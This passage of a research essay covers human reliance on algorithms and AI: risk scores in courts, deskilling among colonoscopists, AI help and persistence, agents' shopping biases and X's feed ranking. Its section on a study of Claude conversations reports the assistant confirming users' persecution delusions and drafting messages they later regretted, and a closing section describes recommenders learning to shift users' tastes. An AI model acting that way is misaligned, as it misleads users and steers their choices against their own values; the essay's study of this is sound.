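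Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that a risk score's influence on sentencing in Virginia faded over time. The state wanted to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and judges followed the score-based recommendation to do so in 44 per cent of cases. When the score was new, offenders just inside the low-risk category received clearly shorter sentences than those just outside it. This gap soon shrank, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who avoided jail and prison fell from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent in the later ones.

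The judges may have tried the score and found it useless. Stevenson and Doleac quote one judge from an earlier study as saying, "I also don't go to psychics." The judges also had aims that the score did not account for. Because young people reoffend more, an offender under 30 received 13 extra points, while five or more previous incarcerations added only nine. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among offenders with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail and prison. If the judges had followed the score in every case, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones. Many of the overrides therefore probably reflected judgments about what sentence a person deserved, which the score could only partly inform, rather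 than mistakes about risk.

### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students worked on a simulated flight task. Those with an imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong instructions even though their instruments contradicted them.

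Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, including some bad ones, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They were more forgiving of a person's mistakes. Some companies worry enough about this reaction to disguise their software. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) mentions the clothing company Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes using both algorithms and human stylists but puts a personal note from a stylist in every box.

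In experiments by Logg and colleagues, members of the public gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This "algorithm appreciation" weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly, and their accuracy suffered as a result.

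These findings suggest that people are likely to trust an algorithm when they know little about the subject, have not seen it fail and would otherwise rely on a stranger. They are likely to resist it when they are experienced, have seen its mistakes and would otherwise rely on themselves. Judges fit the second description well. Workload and a person's style of thinking also matter, according to research on automation bias that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. A patient asking a chatbot about a rash is in a very different position from a judge, so the court results may be a poor guide to such uses.

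Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court studies should ease fears of automation bias. Frequent overrides alone don't justify that conclusion, since a judge could reject much good advice and still accept bad advice. The Wisconsin trial is better evidence. Blindly following the PSA would have led the judge to impose needless bail much more often, but the trial found no significant increase.

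Trust and distrust of a model can each be justified. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), people and a statistical model forecast about equally well. The most accurate forecasters tended to be those who could tell when the model would help, and too much confidence in it could make forecasts worse.

### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Many institutions hope to combine the strengths of people and machines by having a person check the system's output. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed people.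 The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they tested systems much weaker than those of 2026. Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar problem with a more capable system in a trial with 50 American doctors, published in 2024. Doctors who could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for doctors who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the cases were written summaries, so someone had already examined the patients and chosen what to write down.

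Such results create pressure to remove the person, as a simple example shows. Suppose a system approves or rejects 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 80 of its decisions, which corrects 30 errors but adds 50 new ones. That leaves 120 errors, and the insurer has also paid the reviewer's salary. Now suppose a new version gets only 20 claims wrong. If the reviewer still overrides 80 decisions, even one who caught every mistake would add 60 new ones, leaving three times as many errors as the system alone. A sensible reviewer would start to override less, but would then have less and less to do.

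A manager who compares these totals might dismiss the reviewer, or keep the reviewer and discourage overrides. Discouraging overrides could displace human decision-making without anyone losing a job. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring that would give the manager some support. It found that hiring managers who more often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse employees.

Another remedy is to let only the most skilled people override the system, but an institution would have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of the judges beat the tool, but their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones did. An institution could also give reviewers information that the system lacks. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions alone did not make radiologists more accurate on average, but adding contextual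 information about the case did. Counting errors is a fair test only if the count covers everything the decision is meant to achieve. A Virginia judge who spared a 20-year-old might look like a bad reviewer if only reoffending were counted.

### Conditions that favour handover

Better performance did not persuade most judges to give up their decisions. Where people do hand over decisions, other conditions probably matter at least as much as performance, and the clearest is the number of decisions to be made. Suppose a billion people open a social media feed each day and the operator must rank 500 posts for each of them, which makes 500 billion judgements a day. A worker who judged one post per second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so the operator would need more than 17 million workers.

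The software replaced simpler arrangements, such as one front page for every reader or a list of friends' posts in chronological order. No editor had ever done this job, so the handover involved no contest between a person and a machine over the same decision. People still set the software's goals and can test and change it, but they cannot review its choices one by one.

The volume of decisions seems to lead people to hand them over when there are more than they can handle, not merely when they are busy. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. They had strong reason to accept the tool's assessment, but they often didn't.

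Cost and competition probably also push institutions to hand over decisions, but the court studies can't test either effect. A judge who follows a risk score still has to hold the hearing, so following it saves almost nothing. An insurer that lets software settle claims saves the wages of the people who used to read them, and might accept slightly worse decisions in return. Courts also have no competitors, whereas a lender that takes a week over each application may lose customers to one that answers in seconds, however good its loan officers are. Cost and competition might therefore lead institutions to hand over decisions even to a system that performs worse than people, a possibility Premise 1 does not cover.

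Liability has clearer effects, and they can work in either direction. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low risk score can protect a judge from blame for a release. Virginia's score for sex offenders was meant to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but after the state adopted it, people with rape convictions became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac think low scores made judges feel safer about leniency. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports a similar pattern in bail decisions, where recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. This fits the idea that the recommendations reduced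 judges' liability for mistakes.

The same fear can make judges more likely to follow harsher advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Following the tool had become safer for the judges, although it was no more accurate than before.

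Finally, it matters who may override the system and how hard it is to do so. Judges in all these studies were free to depart from the recommendation. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, and they did so in about 8 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough because officers and judges do different jobs. People can also find a system more acceptable if they have the right to override it. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

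Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores will have much effect in court unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring them. A government could introduce such a penalty unless the law guarantees human discretion, much as a delivery firm can penalise couriers who leave the app's route. Judges would then follow the scores without having come to trust them.

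## What happens to people who rely on AI for decisions

People who let an AI system do part of their work get less practice at that part and may lose the ability to do it unaided, which researchers call deskilling. Judges who overrule a risk score are still practising their own judgement.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. AI software can analyse the video live and draw boxes around possible growths. The software helps with the search, but the doctor still decides what to remove.

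### Doctors without their AI

The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a common measure of the doctor's performance. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

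Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of those done in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of those done in the three months after. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent.

A trial that began after the software arrived would have compared the doctors' rate of 25.3 per cent with AI to their 22.4 per cent without it, and would have shown an improvement. But the rate with AI was no better than the 28.4 per cent the doctors had achieved before the software arrived, and was possibly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for other specialists, Zhou (2025) answers that the suspicion is hard to support without knowing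 whether the unaided doctors in each trial had already been using AI.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from the waiting list, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

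A comparison with similar centres that did not use AI would have helped show whether the software caused the drop from about 28 to 22 per cent that winter. If those centres had seen the same drop, the cause would probably have been something else, but if they had stayed at 28 per cent, the case against the software would be strong.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill, and concentration might return much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

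In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the researchers found no lasting loss or gain in skill.

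Pedersen and colleagues reconcile the two studies by suggesting that the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, may have suffered a temporary effect that disappears once the AI has gone. This is plausible, but the Norwegian study was a weak test of deskilling. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their results are also compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that whole group had gained up to two years of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

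### Whether the AI helped

Deskilling is a stronger argument against a tool if the tool does little good. Several trials in 2026 clarified what AI adds to colonoscopy. The largest was in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, randomly selected which facilities got the software first, then compared the 42 that received it with the 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent in the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent in the others.

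The objection that Budzyń and colleagues raised against earlier trials does not apply to this result. Dominitz and colleagues compared doctors' performance with AI to their own performance before it arrived, and the other facilities show what would probably have happened without it. The gain of nearly five percentage points is therefore real even if the doctors had become worse at working unaided, which the study could not determine.

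Elsewhere the benefit was smaller or less certain. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomly assigned patients at four Taiwanese hospitals to colonoscopy with or without AI. Among the 1,356 patients in the final analysis, doctors found adenomas in 58.5 per cent with AI and 53.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Less experienced doctors found them in 58.0 per cent with AI and 47.9 per cent without. In a German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, doctors found adenomas in 34.5 per cent of patients with AI and 32.9 per cent without, which was not a significant difference. All ten doctors in that trial had more than ten years' experience.

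Most of the extra adenomas found in Taiwan measured 5 millimetres or less, and doctors there found no more advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer. Despite the loss in Poland, doctors there found as many advanced adenomas per unaided examination after they began using AI as before. The software's benefit and the harm from relying on it may therefore both mostly concern growths that would never have hurt anyone.

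Fewer cancers would be better evidence of benefit. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which cancers that appeared between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. This is encouraging, but the comparison with earlier practice has the same weakness as the Polish study.

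Premise 3, that each use can benefit whoever adopts it, thus holds for finding adenomas, most clearly among less experienced doctors. Based on its results, the VA decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A quarter of the 124 VA doctors who answered a survey worried about relying on the software too much. Dominitz compares the software to a car's reversing camera, which may make drivers worse at parking without one but may also prevent accidents. Universal adoption makes sense on the evidence the VA had, but it also removes the facilities without AI that researchers could use as a comparison to see whether doctors' unaided skill is declining.

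### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Randomised experiments avoid the problems of a before-and-after study. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online with 1,222 American adults. One group worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group had no AI at any point. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

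The first two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table gives the results for the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after using AI | Correct, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
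|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in correct answers in the three experiments were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared. The effect on correct answers shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Since this was also the largest experiment, the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the paper's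 title suggests.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of users said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The two kinds of user had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

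These experiments do not quite show deskilling. People in the control group had solved 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves and seen the correct answer whenever they made a mistake. The AI group missed much of this practice, so some of them may have failed to learn something rather than lost an ability. But five reading questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading, so the gap in that experiment more likely reflects a difference in effort. Participants had little reason to try hard, because they were paid the same however many problems they solved.

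Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months. They suggest it might build up because people who get used to answers in seconds may come to find unaided work unusually slow and tiring, which makes them more likely to ask for help again. Such people may also never find out what they could have managed alone.

### Relationships, health and other personal matters

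Unlike fraction problems, many decisions in private life depend on what the person values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of a harm they call situational disempowerment in how people use Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. The term covers false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements and actions that do not fit a person's values.

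They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is only scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or the person might understand the facts and care about the forest but be too busy to write to the planners, and the assistant might draft a comment that misstates their position. This last person could still have written a good comment. Situational disempowerment concerns what happens on a particular occasion, so it can occur without any loss of ability.

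A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: The assistant might give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential: The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
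- Action distortion potential: The user leaves actions that express their values to the assistant, such as what to write to that partner.

The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could misuse this power, but whether the patient is worse off depends on what the doctor does with it.

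Researchers used Claude models to filter and rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read them. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for potential reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these each day.

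The potential for AI to displace users' own judgement was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health and under 1 per cent of those about software. The assistant agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented claims outright, which was rare. In the worst cases, it agreed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user and treated technical glitches as proof. Other users asked what to write to someone they were dating, sent the reply word for word and came back for the next message.

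Actual harm is harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues looked for people who acted on false beliefs or expressed regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but they could have recognised it only if the user voiced regret in the same conversation.

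The researchers reasonably think these figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot. But errors could also push the figures up. A model that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points, which is more than the whole rate for actions. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise.

The study tracked changes over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before then, but the rise was gradual, which suggests that the models were not the only cause. A shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of it either, because the rate also rose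 within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The people who give ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and troubling conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also did so when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that their value judgements or actions had been distorted. This fits the idea that people dislike being misled or steered but often don't notice it at the time. Sharma and colleagues add that the higher approval could reflect a robust human wish to defer to others. They cannot tell how the same users would have rated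 a more cautious answer. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that an assistant has served someone well, particularly since companies use such ratings in training.

### When a lost skill matters

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only when they need that skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but now has GPS, for example, is not disempowered, because they can still get where they want to go.

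The GPS example works because GPS is accurate and nearly always available. When it might not be, older navigation skills still have some value. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. A doctor who can't find adenomas without AI faces a similar risk. Patients lose nothing while the software works, but they may be harmed if it fails or if the doctor moves to a clinic without it.

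A skill can also matter because people need it to check the tool. Sailors can check a GPS position against the coastline without knowing how to navigate by the stars. But someone who can't read contracts will find it harder to judge whether a chatbot has summarised one correctly. Fractions are an intermediate case, because a calculator handles them well, but Liu and colleagues point out that pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra.

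The comparison with GPS is least convincing for decisions about personal life. GPS gives directions to a destination the traveller has already chosen. Someone writing a difficult letter to their brother may discover, while looking for the words, that they are more hurt than angry. An assistant that writes the letter for them may save them an hour but also take away this chance to work out what they want. For someone who already knows what they want but has trouble with spelling, the same help may make them better able to act on their values.

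### Agents that act for their users

A user who copies a message from a chatbot has a moment to reconsider before sending it. Personal agents, which act through the user's accounts, can remove that moment. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. Meta sells a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people let Muse act for them, or for which tasks.

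Sharma and colleagues count actions taken on a person's behalf as that person's actions, so an agent that buys something against its user's values disempowers the user. Their method would often miss such cases because it depends on people expressing regret in a conversation, and someone who never saw the alternatives may not know there is anything to regret.

Experiments in simulated markets show that a product's position on a page and the speed of a seller's reply can influence what AI agents buy. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they differed in which columns they preferred. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those the shop endorsed. Sellers could gain substantial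 sales by making small changes to their descriptions to suit AI buyers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft found that agents had such a strong tendency to accept the first offer they received that replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product.

Human shoppers also favour whatever is at the top of the page, and may well do worse than an agent that compares 50 products in a minute. The models in both experiments were from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may choose better. The experiments show that an agent's choice can depend on things its user never asked it to consider. A user who approves the purchase of a sensible kettle at a fair price would have to repeat the search to learn that the agent had passed over a better one.

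### Taking a decision back

Stopping can become harder the longer people rely on an AI assistant or agent, even though being able to cancel at any time makes handing decisions to it seem safe. Suppose someone spends three hours a month on household bills, insurance and tax, and an agent cuts this to ten minutes. If they stopped using it after a month, they would go back to three hours. After five years, they may no longer know which accounts they have, how the tax form works or what a reasonable insurance quote looks like, and the first month without the agent might take nine hours.

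Losing a skill also makes it harder for people to tell when they should stop relying on AI. Someone who has an agent pay their bills could at first have noticed that it was overpaying for insurance. After five years they might not notice, so they would see less reason to take the job back even if the agent had become worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work also comes to feel harder than it is. If so, people may overestimate how hard it would be to stop using the agent.

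How hard it is to go back to working without AI probably depends on what the person could do before they started using it. The Norwegian doctors had all learned colonoscopy before they used the software, and they worked about as well after it was gone. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but someone who has relied on AI since childhood may never have learned the skill at all. Still, early use does not necessarily prevent learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, although the study included only six doctors.

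An obvious precaution is to keep practising unaided. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of the autopilot would weaken their skills. It is uncertain how much practice is enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it, so if AI caused their decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution.

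Recovering a skill does not undo decisions already made. A person who left a partner on a chatbot's advice may not be able to resume the relationship, even if they learn to trust their own judgement again. Some of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs ended relationships or lost money. Sharma and colleagues argue that such effects can compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't their own end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions.

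## How recommendation systems can change what people want

People usually come to an AI assistant with a question or a task, but they may open a social media feed only to pass the time. The feed's recommendation system learns from what they do there and chooses posts to suit their tastes, but those posts may also change their tastes. Researchers call this effect a preference shift.

### How a feed ranks posts

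In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the code and weights behind its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code written with the help of AI, describes what happens when a user opens the app. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The software picks the others from accounts the user doesn't follow, using a learned profile of the user and a record of their recent activity.

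A model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. It estimates the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p is a prediction, such as the chance of a reply, and w is the weight that X gives it. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234.

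Suppose a user follows a friend, who has posted a photo of her allotment, and a columnist, who has posted an insult about cyclists. The table shows each post's score, calculated from made-up predictions and X's weights for these three actions.

| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
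| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.127 | | 0.303 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the insult ranks first because the user is eight times as likely to reply to it. If the predicted chance of a report rose to 0.15 per cent, the insult's score would drop to 0.069 and the photo would rank first. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done, so some users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would hardly affect the ranking.

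The software then cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and may lift one post by a little-known author to around 15th place. It selects 50 posts, checks whether its rules allow each of them, and shows 35.

The software records what the user does next, which affects the candidate posts it finds on later visits. Engineers can also use these records to train the next version of the model. The records cover only posts that the system showed. A user who sees mostly arguments has little else to respond to, and the next predictions will reflect that.

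### What people click and what they want

A feed like this uses behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences "revealed" if they are inferred from people's choices and "stated" if people report them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that revealed preferences can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness.

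A recommendation platform has been compared to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

In their model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has a chance p of drawing the impulsive self straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. After each item there is also a chance q that the reflective self is still interested. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if the user spent it on something else. For users who visit at all, the averages are:

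items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time after that.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective self wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each. If p is 0, the user leaves after ten items with a benefit of 10. If p is 0.9, the user views nine more items and loses 1 on each, which reduces the benefit to 1. If the posts had instead held the reflective self's interest for all 19 items, the benefit would have been 19, but the platform would have recorded the same session length.

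If p rose above about 0.91, visits would do the user more harm than good, and the reflective self would stop making them. On a platform that kept raising p, engagement would therefore rise steadily and then collapse, much as people give up an addictive product all at once. But Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that some compelling content is also more worthwhile, so engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point.

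In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the real ones, which is open to dispute. People who say in a survey that they want documentaries but then watch football may be describing the person they would like to be. Still, if users consistently disliked what a feed showed them, that would be a reason to doubt that the feed was giving them what they wanted.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The users wanted to see the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the latest tweets,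 by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

One would expect this if the algorithm appealed to an impulsive self, but it doesn't prove that impulse is the explanation. People who answer questions about twenty tweets read them more carefully than people scrolling. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

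When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten, the new lists were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Choosing the less hostile tweet whenever two had the same rating largely solved this problem. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of them selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with millions.

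X has since replaced the ranker that Milli and colleagues audited. One change that bears on their findings concerns viewing time. The 2023 formula did not appear to include predictions of how long people would pause over a tweet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this, because people slow down to look at things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula counts viewing time at 0.004 points per second, so 25 seconds add 0.1 points, as much as the 20 per cent chance of a like in the example above.

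X has also increased the penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested", a signal users give deliberately. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads the December 2026 code and puts the penalty's weight at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which may stop those posts from earning points for the replies they get.

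Another approach is to let people set the ranking themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change.

### When changing the user pays

The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model have fixed tastes. If tastes depend on what people see, a recommendation system may be able to increase engagement by changing those tastes.

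A recommendation system's incentive to change what people want depends partly on the period over which it maximises engagement. A system that maximises the chance of the next click won't recommend something less likely to be clicked now in order to get more clicks next week. But companies increasingly want to maximise engagement over a longer period. They often use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out sequences of actions and learns which bring the most total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites published work on such recommenders by YouTube and Meta.

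Suppose a user likes cookery and clicks on 0.5 posts a day when the feed serves that taste. Over ten days, this earns the system 5 clicks. Alternatively, the system could show celebrity feuds for three days. The user clicks on only 0.3 posts a day at first but acquires a taste for feuds, and clicks on 0.8 a day for the remaining seven days:

(3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.8) = 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5 clicks

A system designed to maximise only the next click would keep recommending cookery, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Over five days the two plans tie at 2.5 clicks each, and over any longer period the feuds bring in more. The system then gets more clicks by changing the user's tastes, though nobody at the company intended this and the software has no concept of a taste. During training, sequences that start with feuds bring in more clicks, so the software learns to produce them.

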